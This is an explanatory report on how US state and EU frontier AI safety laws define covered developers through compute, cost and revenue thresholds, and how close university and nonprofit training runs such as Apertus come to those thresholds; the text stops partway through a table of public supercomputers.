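# What frontier AI safety obligations would cost universities and nonprofit labs

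## Frontier AI safety duties, and the universities and nonprofits that train models

Frontier AI safety obligations are legal duties governments place on developers of the most powerful general-purpose artificial intelligence models. Legislators wrote them to address rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack on its own, or escaping its operators' control. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such duties since 2024, and a federal bill is before the US Congress. Most of these developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but universities and nonprofit organisations train models too. Some professors objected that an early and demanding bill of this kind, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, would burden them.

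### Weights, compute and the meaning of "frontier"

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model produces from a given input. During training, a computer feeds the model text or other data, measures how far off the output is, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Anyone who has the finished weights can run and alter the model without the developer's help, which is why theft is a major concern in these laws. The common way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which continues training from the finished weights on additional data and usually takes a small fraction of the original computation.

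Many academic and nonprofit developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, so that other researchers can examine the models and build on them. Posting weights for download would count as deployment under California's current law, the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, because the term includes making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Deployment triggers some of the law's duties.

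A law that applies before a model's release needs a test that the developer can run in advance. The usual test is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that go into training the model. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Several US state laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. In SB 1047, the California Legislature defined a "computing cluster" as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum and would take longer.

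A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training compute exceeds a law's threshold. Each law sets its own threshold, and some add criteria based on the cost of the compute or how much the developer earns. A model or developer that meets a law's criteria is covered, meaning it is subject to that law's duties.

### What a covered developer has to do

Security duties require a developer to protect its weights against theft and tampering by outsiders or its own staff. Testing duties require it to check whether the model could help cause a catastrophe and to document how it checked. An audit duty requires it to have an outside body confirm that it followed the law and its own plan. Reporting duties require it to publish documents about its models and to notify the authorities of serious incidents within a fixed time. Liability makes the developer pay penalties or damages when it breaks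 the rules or its model does harm. Some proposals would also require developers to buy insurance against such harm, but the developer duties in SB 1047, as the legislature passed it, did not include insurance.

Many of these duties depend on a document that the developer writes. In SB 1047 it was the safety and security protocol, a written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks. Later state laws replace it with a "frontier AI framework", which differs in substance as well as name. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against models that pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and to write a protocol specific enough for a third party to tell whether they had followed it. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches ten topics, from the security of unreleased weights to the dangers of using a model internally, and then to comply with its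 own description. Because a developer under SB 53 sets a good part of its own burden, the cost is harder to predict from the statute alone.

These duties concern extreme harms. SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes, or comparably grave harm. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York and Illinois use the same definition as SB 53.

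### Where each law stands in December 2026

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 and the Senate a day later, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It remains the most demanding of the state measures. Before training a model, a covered developer would have had to secure it, build the ability to shut it down promptly and adopt its safety protocol. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom's veto message called for rules with a firmer empirical basis, a state working group produced a report on them, and a much narrower bill followed in 2025.

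That bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. Legislators had dropped the shutdown capability, the duties before training and the yearly audit. The remaining duties come in two tiers. Any developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a short transparency report when it deploys a model. The report includes details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. An ordinary model card (the information sheet commonly published with a model) is enough if it contains them. Only a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a framework and summarise its risk assessments. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists those summaries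 among every frontier developer's duties, but the law requires them only from large ones. A small nonprofit lab can therefore largely meet the publication requirement with a page of facts, without a testing programme.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gave the act its current form, which is close to SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment replaced an earlier compute test with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their previous level. The National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*, reports that the state has opened a registration portal for large developers and that its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on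 17 November. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new state centre at Binghamton University will help review the frameworks that companies submit. Under the codified New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026), the act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models.

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It applies from 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to have a yearly outside audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to mandate such audits. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. Like California, and unlike New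 York, Illinois protects employees who report dangers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that they may also contact the Illinois Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. The duties in the engrossed bill, the version one chamber passes and sends to the other, include no exemption for universities.

The table shows where the four measures differ most. The entries come from the bills, except SB 53's penalty, which comes from Morrison Foerster.

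| Measure | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside audit | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 72 hours | Yearly from 2026 | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat: 10% of the market price of the training compute, then 30% |
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
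| SB 315 (Illinois) | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million |

In New York and Illinois those penalties reach only large frontier developers. A smaller one would still owe incident reports and a transparency report.

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Heavier duties, including model evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this status if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models.

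Congress could still change the American rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that also has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, in July 2026. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published an outline on 19 November under which stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that Obernolte has not signed on to her changes. For now, the only binding duties in the United States come from state law.

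### Permission or disclosure

Under a licensing regime, a developer needs a public authority's permission before it trains or releases a model, and the authority may refuse. Under a disclosure law, it can go ahead without permission as long as it publishes, files and reports what the law requires. Waiting for a licence can delay a project for as long as the authority takes to decide, which is awkward for a research group whose grant has an end date. The expense of disclosure is mostly staff time and legal advice, plus an auditor's fee where there is an audit.

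None of the four state measures requires developers to get a licence. SB 1047 came closest, since it would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But developers would have assessed that risk themselves, and would have had up to 30 days after first releasing the model to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance. The Attorney General would have enforced the bill by suing.

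New York and Illinois do have a registration requirement that resembles a licence. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and three contact persons, and includes nothing about the model's safety. A university would leave the part about owners blank. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The requirement could become more demanding, since Morrison Foerster notes that New York's new oversight office has broad power to make rules and may add reporting requirements.

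### Four kinds of non-commercial developer

"Academic and nonprofit AI" lumps together organisations with quite different money and legal standing.

Whether a university is public or private may matter as much as its size. SB 1047, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all place their duties on a "person", and each ends its definition of that word with "any other nongovernmental organization". This wording could be read to exclude government bodies, including state universities, though the text does not settle the question. Under that reading, the University of Illinois might be exempt from a duty that would bind Northwestern, a private university in the same state.

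Independent nonprofit labs have no owners or students and rely on donations and grants. One example is the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which trains the open-weight OLMo models. Exemptions written for universities do not cover these labs. New York's exemption applies only to accredited colleges and universities and one state-backed consortium.

That consortium, Empire AI, belongs to another group, public supercomputing consortia, in which governments or universities pool money for a machine that none of them would buy alone. The New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024) defines it as a not-for-profit corporation set up to build and manage a state-owned computing facility at the University at Buffalo. SB 53 provides for planning a similar public cluster in California, CalCompute, if the legislature funds the work. A consortium like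 this may train models itself, which makes it an academic developer if universities lead it, or it may only host other people's training runs. SB 1047 would also have placed duties on the host, requiring the operator of a large enough cluster to identify any customer using enough compute to train a covered model, assess whether the customer meant to train one, and keep records for seven years.

The remaining case is a nonprofit that controls a company. The best-known example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the commercial arm since creating it in 2019 and kept control through a restructuring in October 2025. Having a charitable parent does not exempt a developer, because the revenue test adds up the income of all its affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer or whom the developer controls. OpenAI is already covered, and The Paypers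 lists it among the developers that must register in New York by 1 January 2027. Unlike a physics department or a donor-funded lab, it can pay for compliance from commercial revenue.

The questions for universities, independent nonprofit labs and public consortia are whether any of them is covered, or likely to be soon, and what the duties would cost an institution that is covered.

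## How compute, cost and revenue thresholds decide who is covered

In California, New York and Illinois, a university that develops a model calculates for itself whether it is a frontier model, and no official decides this in advance. The university can do nearly all of the calculation before training starts.

The first threshold is training compute, which engineers estimate for an ordinary language model by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data (a token is a word or a piece of one) and then by six. A model with 70 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixteenth of the state laws' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Under SB 53 the developer must add the compute for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers) or other material modification.

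Legislators have changed the financial threshold more than any other part of the test. SB 1047 based it on the cost of the compute, while SB 53 bases it on the developer's revenue. Universities tend to have large revenues and small computing budgets, so they are more likely to meet a revenue threshold than a compute-cost threshold.

### "Or" and "and" in SB 1047

The definition of a covered model in SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill, changed repeatedly between March and August 2024. The March text set no cost threshold. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), it covered a model if the developer trained it with more than 10^26 FLOP, or if one could reasonably expect it to perform similarly on commonly used benchmarks.

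Because the bill joined its two conditions with "or", meeting either one was enough. A university group that trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have been covered if the model scored as well as one trained with twenty times the compute. This could easily happen, because training methods become more efficient every year and a small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one.

How often a cheap model would have been covered because of its performance depended on the year of the comparison. The committee's analysis records that Wiener had agreed to strike the words "in 2024" from the definition. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post by the blogger thezvi about the June changes, still describes the standard as what 10^26 FLOP would have achieved in 2024. A modest academic training run would eventually have met a standard fixed in 2024. If the standard moved with the frontier, a cheap model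 would have had to match the best models of its own year, which is much harder.

Under the March text, a covered developer could avoid most of the safeguards by making a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or was close to having, a hazardous capability. The developer had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury and send its reasons to a new state office, which might well have made a professor hesitate to sign. thezvi thought a later version of this exemption dealt well with models behind the frontier, since their developers only had to point out that they were behind.

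In June the definition changed to require both more than 10^26 FLOP and a compute price above $100 million. That same month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed removing the exemption for safe models, and the final bill has no such exemption.

The combined test covers a model once its training compute exceeds the larger of 10^26 FLOP and 10^26 × ($100 million ÷ *p*), where *p* is the market price of 10^26 FLOP. thezvi cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's rough estimate that *p* is $70 million, which puts the threshold at about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Clark's figure for older chips was $110 million, which leaves the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The threshold rises as compute gets cheaper, and thezvi, who wanted the stronger bill, objected to this.

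The three training runs below are hypothetical and use Clark's price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP. The last column shows whether the run would make its developer at least a "frontier developer", the lower of SB 53's two tiers.

| Training run | March 2024 text | June 2024 and final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP, $3.5 million, benchmark scores like those of a 10^26 model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
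| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, $84 million | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $140 million | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Under the bill that the California Legislature passed, a developer would have had to make a reasonable assessment of compute cost, using average market prices for cloud compute at the start of training. A university that owned its machines, or had free time on a national supercomputer, would have counted that compute at the market rate. Salaries and data would not have counted. A fall in prices during training would have made no difference, so a developer could have known at the start whether its model would be covered.

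Under the final bill, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds by regulation every year from 2027, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. It could not have changed the $100 million threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. So even if the agency had cut the compute threshold to 10^24 FLOP, a $5 million academic run would still have been outside the bill. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, only new legislation could have changed the dollar figure in the June text as well.

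thezvi concluded that it made no sense to say the bill would affect academics. On the definition of a covered model that seems right, with one small qualification. thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, notes that some whistleblower protections would still have applied below $100 million. In the final text those protections bind developers of covered models and their contractors, so a university group that tested models under contract to a large company could have come under them.

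### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Academic groups often fine-tune an existing open-weight model, so they also had reason to care about the rules for altered models. The March draft made the original developer responsible for much of what others did with its model. Its definition of "hazardous capability" included abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model.

The draft that thezvi discusses introduced a rule that anyone who fine-tuned a model using more than 25% of its original training compute became responsible for the result. To apply that rule, the fine-tuner had to know how much compute the original developer had used, and the draft required the original developer to provide that information. The Assembly committee's version replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the final bill, someone fine-tuning a covered model would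 have become the developer of a new covered model only if they used at least that much compute and it cost more than $10 million.

At Clark's price, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost $21 million, so at first the dollar floor would have excluded nobody. It would have started to exclude people once the price of 10^26 FLOP fell below about $33 million.

The final text also seems to contain a drafting error. The original developer keeps some responsibility for a fine-tuned copy that counts as a "covered model derivative", but a copy counts only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a $50,000 academic fine-tune was neither a covered model nor a covered model derivative, so nobody would have had any obligations for it.

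Under SB 53, a graduate student who spends an afternoon fine-tuning a 10^26 FLOP open-weight model does not become a "frontier developer." The student would seem to have made a frontier model, because the compute counted for a model includes the original training run as well as later changes. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, and the student has used almost none. Because the definition includes intent, a developer that starts a run planned to pass 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer from the start, even if the run later fails.

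### Whether a state university is a "person"

SB 1047's definition of a "person" includes individuals, firms, partnerships, corporations and associations. It does not require making a profit, so it covers private universities and nonprofit labs.

It is harder to tell whether the bill covers a state university. The list ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", and "other" suggests that everything earlier in the list is nongovernmental too. But the list also includes "corporation" without qualification, and the state constitution calls the University of California's governing board a corporation. The bill's findings also credit "public and private universities" with helping California lead in AI, though praise in a preamble is weak evidence of who has duties under the bill.

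The first reading looks stronger. California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2006, when it held that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's False Claims Act, although charter schools were. But that case involved large damages against public bodies, so a court might be more willing to apply a disclosure law to a state university.

The chapter of California's SB 53 that sets out the duties does not define "person," so a court would have to apply general rules about when a statute binds public bodies. Until a court does, a private university such as Stanford has to assume that it is a person, while the University of California can argue that it is not.

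SB 1047's list also included any "group of persons acting in concert", which could have affected academic consortia. If three universities had each contributed 4 × 10^25 FLOP to one model, none would have reached 10^26 alone, but the state could have treated them as one developer, subject to the price test. SB 53 has no equivalent phrase, so whether the universities counted as one developer would probably depend on whether they had set up a single legal body to train the model.

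### Duties for operators of large clusters

SB 1047's duties for operators applied to computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, a threshold that stayed the same from the March draft to the final one. The machines also had to be connected at more than 100 gigabits per second and be usable for training AI. An H100, a common Nvidia training chip of the time, performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format often used for training, so a cluster needed around 100,000 of them to qualify.

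The operator of such a machine would have had few duties until a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, which in the final bill meant more than $100 million worth. The operator would then have had to identify and assess the customer, record its business purpose and means of payment, and check all this again before any later run of that size. It would also have had to log internet addresses and access times and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. The maximum penalty was $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations.

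The bill did not define "customer". The request for credit card or account numbers suggests that a customer is a paying outsider, and a professor who uses the campus cluster is not clearly one. Earlier drafts also required operators to publish uniform prices but allowed free or discounted access for academic institutions. The final bill dropped both provisions.

The bill proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to be set up within the University of California if possible. If a state university is not a "person", CalCompute would have been exempt from the duties on cluster operators, whatever its size. SB 53 places no duties on cluster operators.

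### SB 53's revenue line

SB 53 initially defined a "large developer" by compute alone. The July 2025 draft described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) covered anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The committee added a $100 million annual revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September the threshold was $500 million, and it separated large frontier developers from other frontier developers.

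The July draft would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, but the definition could not have been extended to less well-resourced developers unless the legislature agreed. Amendments removed the Attorney General's power and left the Department of Technology to make recommendations, according to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

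SB 53 has no counterpart to SB 1047's $100 million minimum compute cost. Under SB 1047, falling prices would have raised the amount of compute needed for coverage. SB 53's threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP while the cost of reaching it drops, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that more developers could come within the law as a result. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold in the autumn of 2025.

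SB 53 does not define "gross revenues" or limit its revenue test to income from AI. For a university, the term would most naturally include tuition, research grants and patient fees at its hospitals. Stanford takes in billions of dollars a year, the University of California takes in tens of billions, and many other research universities are well over the $500 million threshold. Berkeley could not count only its own budget, because it legally belongs to the Regents, the board that runs all of the University of California's campuses and hospitals.

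Many research universities already meet the revenue threshold for the heavier tier and are outside the law only because they have not trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Training one such model would put a university directly in the same tier as OpenAI, assuming the law counts it as a "person."

After the same run, an independent nonprofit lab with an income of $100 million would owe only the lighter tier's duties and would not face SB 53's civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents could still sue the lab over retaliation. An unusually large gift might change the lab's position if donations count as revenue. A university would not benefit from moving its AI project into a separate nonprofit that it controlled, because the university would be an affiliate and its income would still count.

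Legislators seem unlikely to have intended this. SB 53 instructs the Department of Technology to keep the large tier for "well-resourced" developers. Revenue is a fair proxy for resources in a software company, which can spend much of what it earns as it likes, but a university cannot spend a cancer research grant or a surgeon's fees on an AI safety team.

Fixed thresholds also give developers a reason to stay just below them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that critics worry companies will stay slightly below the compute threshold, or arrange their business to stay under the revenue threshold. A university can't do much about its revenue, but it could plan a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP and avoid the law entirely. This might do little harm to the research, since a tenth less compute usually makes only a small difference to a model.

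### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York made the same change from spending to income, within a single law. Under the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in 2025, a large developer had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A frontier model needed both 10^26 FLOP and a compute cost above $100 million, but for a distilled model, which learns from a frontier model's outputs, $5 million was enough. A distilled model alone would rarely have made a university a large developer, because the university would still have needed to spend more than $100 million in total.

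The March 2026 amendment replaced the compute-cost test with a revenue test. A university with a large income and a small computing budget can no longer rely on its low compute spending to stay out of the large tier, though it can still rely on the academic exemption. The change helped small nonprofit labs, because donated compute worth more than $100 million could have put them in the large tier under the old test but would not under the new one.

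Illinois has no university exemption, so a private university can avoid coverage only by staying below the compute threshold. A public university can also argue that it is not a "person" under the law.

The European Union sets a much lower compute threshold and has no cost or revenue threshold. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it used more than 10^23 FLOP in training and can generate text, speech, images or video. A model with 7 billion weights reaches that figure after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens, which some academic groups can easily afford. The duties at this level mostly concern documentation and copyright. The AI Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities and covers models released free of charge, which settles for Europe the question that California left open about state universities. Some research is exempt.

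A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the Act's systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a 10^26 FLOP model, a third is close to SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

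### Changes under way in late 2026

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The first report is due on 1 January 2027. In August, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* showed that none had been filed.

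The department has to consider the views of academics and open-source developers, and it should prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training begins. It can only recommend changes, so moving a threshold would take a new law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still treats which companies to cover as one of the main choices California faces in carrying out SB 53.

A federal law could also influence the result, because the department must align its recommendations with any federal definition as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold matches California's, so the bill would leave California's unchanged.

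The proposals that Governor Newsom's expert panel published on 18 November could change coverage more. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists independent testing and a requirement that developers of large AI systems show they can shut their models down, but no new compute or revenue figure. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes baseline standards for "all AI companies" and independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. If legislators took "all" literally, the thresholds would no longer protect small developers from those duties. Whether a nonprofit lab or a university was covered would then depend on how legislators defined "AI company". They could introduce bills from 7 December.

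## How close academic and nonprofit training runs come to the thresholds

No university, public consortium or independent nonprofit lab is publicly known to have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, the compute threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The largest documented academic run, for the Swiss model Apertus, used about a fifteenth of that, or about two-thirds of the European Union's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Academic developers passed the EU's lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, years ago.

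### The largest runs

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The team's paper, *Apertus* (2025), estimates that training it took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and that the main run used about 6 million accelerator-hours. (An accelerator-hour is one hour of running a chip, such as Nvidia's H100, that performs many calculations at once.) *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), by the engineers who prepared the supercomputer, describes the run as a first for academia at 70 billion weights.

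In October 2026 the same institutions published a successor, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). They continued training the finished 70-billion-weight model on about 2 trillion more tokens so that it could handle images, audio and longer documents. They give no total in FLOP, but they logged each stage's speed in both tokens and FLOP. Dividing the FLOP speed by the token speed gives the FLOP per token, and multiplying that by the tokens processed gives about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for all the logged stages. The last stage, on very long documents, used about three times as many FLOP per token as the first.

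SB 53 adds the compute of later modifications to a model's original training compute, so the relevant figure in California is the sum for both generations, about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That sum excludes the final stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whose compute the team did not log in the same way. The whole Apertus 1.5 project received 9 million accelerator-hours, including experiments and a smaller model. Even if the large model had used every hour at a speed typical of its main training stage, the total for both generations would be about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a sixth of the American threshold.

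Developers of most other academic models publish the number of weights and training tokens, so training compute can be estimated using the standard approximation of six FLOP per weight per token. According to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), the true multiplier is usually between five and eight, so the estimate could be about a fifth too high or a quarter too low. For Apertus, this method gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 7% below the team's own figure.

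The table also includes Evo 2, a DNA model whose development was led by the Arc Institute, a nonprofit lab in California. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that the model has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. The approximation was designed for plain transformers, and Evo 2 is not one, so its figure is rougher than the others.

| Model and developer | Released | Accelerators | Weights × tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Factor short of 10^26 | Source of the figures |
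|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (BigScience, an open research consortium) | July 2022 | 384 Nvidia A100s | 176 billion × 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 260 | Developers' counts, approximation |
| K2-65B (MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, and partners) | May 2024 | Nvidia A100s | 65 billion × 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 180 | Developers' counts, approximation |
| Evo 2 (Arc Institute and partners) | February 2025 | 2,048 H100s | 40 billion × 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 45 | Brixi and colleagues, approximation |
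| OLMo 2 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | March 2025 | H100s | 32 billion × 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 87 | Developers' counts, approximation |
| Apertus 70B (ETH Zurich, EPFL) | September 2025 | Nvidia GH200s | 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | 15 | *Apertus* |
| Marin 32B (led from Stanford) | October 2025 | Google TPUs | 32 billion × 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 81 | Developers' counts, approximation |
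| Apertus 1.5 70B, including the first run | October 2026 | 2,048 GH200s | 70 billion × 17 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 | 13 | Xu and colleagues, derived from logged speeds |

Each model's shortfall from the EU's 10^25 threshold is a tenth of the figure in the sixth column. BLOOM fell short by a factor of 26, and Apertus 1.5 falls short by a factor of about 1.3. Two more upgrades like the latest would bring Apertus to roughly 1.0 × 10^25, close enough that whether it crossed the threshold would depend on how the team counted compute. The EU measures cumulative training compute, so a developer that keeps improving one model could cross the threshold without ever starting a run of that size.

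Every model in the table was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, by factors of about 4 to 79. The language models among them are therefore large enough to count as general-purpose models in Europe, which brings documentation and copyright duties unless a research exemption applies.

In June 2024, when the California Legislature was debating SB 1047, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's threshold as roughly ten times the compute of any existing model. By that estimate, Apertus, which is at the academic frontier in 2026, is about as large as the largest commercial models were two years earlier. A fixed threshold that looked remote then could therefore come within academic reach in time.

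### Time, accelerators and price

How long a run takes depends on four quantities:

time = training compute ÷ (number of accelerators × peak speed of each × utilisation)

Utilisation is the average fraction of peak speed that the accelerators achieve. It is always well below one because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) assumes 40% when estimating the machines behind the largest training runs.

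Suppose a university consortium has 10,000 H100-class accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and achieves 40% utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, reaching 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, and uses about 69 million accelerator-hours. Doubling the number of chips would halve the time but would not change the accelerator-hours or the rental bill.

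SB 1047 would have covered such a run only if the compute cost more than $100 million at market prices, which for 69 million accelerator-hours means a rental price above $1.44 per hour. Jack Clark's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP corresponds to about $1 per hour on these assumptions, or to a higher price with better utilisation.

Newer chips change the break-even price substantially. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which succeeded the H100, reach about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the same 16-bit format. The table compares them with the H100 and with the GH200s used in the first Apertus run, whose figures are scaled up from that run's 6 million hours. Rental prices vary by contract and by month, so the $2 and $3 columns are only illustrative.

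| Hardware and utilisation | Accelerator-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Hourly price at which the run costs $100 million | Cost at $2 per hour | Cost at $3 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 class, 40% | 69 million | $1.44 | $139 million | $208 million |
| GH200, as the first Apertus run used it | 89 million | $1.12 | $178 million | $267 million |
| Blackwell class, 40% | 28 million | $3.60 | $56 million | $83 million |

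A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at $2 an hour would have met both the compute and cost thresholds in SB 1047. On Blackwell chips at $3 an hour, the same run costs $83 million, which is below the bill's $100 million threshold, so the bill would not have covered it. At that price, a run would have needed about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to be covered.

SB 53 has no cost floor, so the newer chips lower the amount a university or donor would need to reach its threshold from about $140 million to between $56 million and $83 million. That is still far more than an ordinary research grant. At $2 an hour, the first Apertus run would have cost about $12 million to rent, though the Swiss team used a national machine and did not pay that price.

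An academic team may also need more hours than the assumed 40% utilisation implies. Xu and colleagues report that the large model's main stages ran at 20% to 33% of the GH200's nominal peak, and that restarts, checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and failures cut the effective rate by roughly another 30%. Across all the logged stages, the effective rate comes to about 18% of peak. The team notes that a power limit on the Swiss machine keeps the chips from reaching their nominal peak, so the percentage understates its efficiency. At 18%, whatever the cause, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 160 million accelerator-hours, more than twice the estimate for H100s at 40%. The laws count operations, so poor utilisation makes a run slower and more expensive but no closer to the threshold.

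### What the public supercomputers could do

Few universities would rent tens of millions of accelerator-hours. They are more likely to apply for time on public supercomputers, several of which could in principle complete a 10^26 FLOP run within a year.

The table starts with El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Pilz and colleagues identify as the largest known public AI supercomputer in March 2025. They estimate that it has 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus, which gives El Capitan a speed of 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. The other three machines use GH200 chips, and their speeds are the number of chips multiplied by a nominal peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second per chip. The last two columns assume that one training run uses the whole machine. The lower utilisation, 21%, is based on the Swiss team's estimate that the first Apertus model would realistically take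 90 days to train on 4,096 chips.

| Machine | Accelerators | Peak speed (16-bit FLOP per second) | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation | Days at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | AMD MI300As | 4.4 × 10^19 | 66 | 123 |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 GH200s | 2.4 × 10^19 | 122 | 228 |
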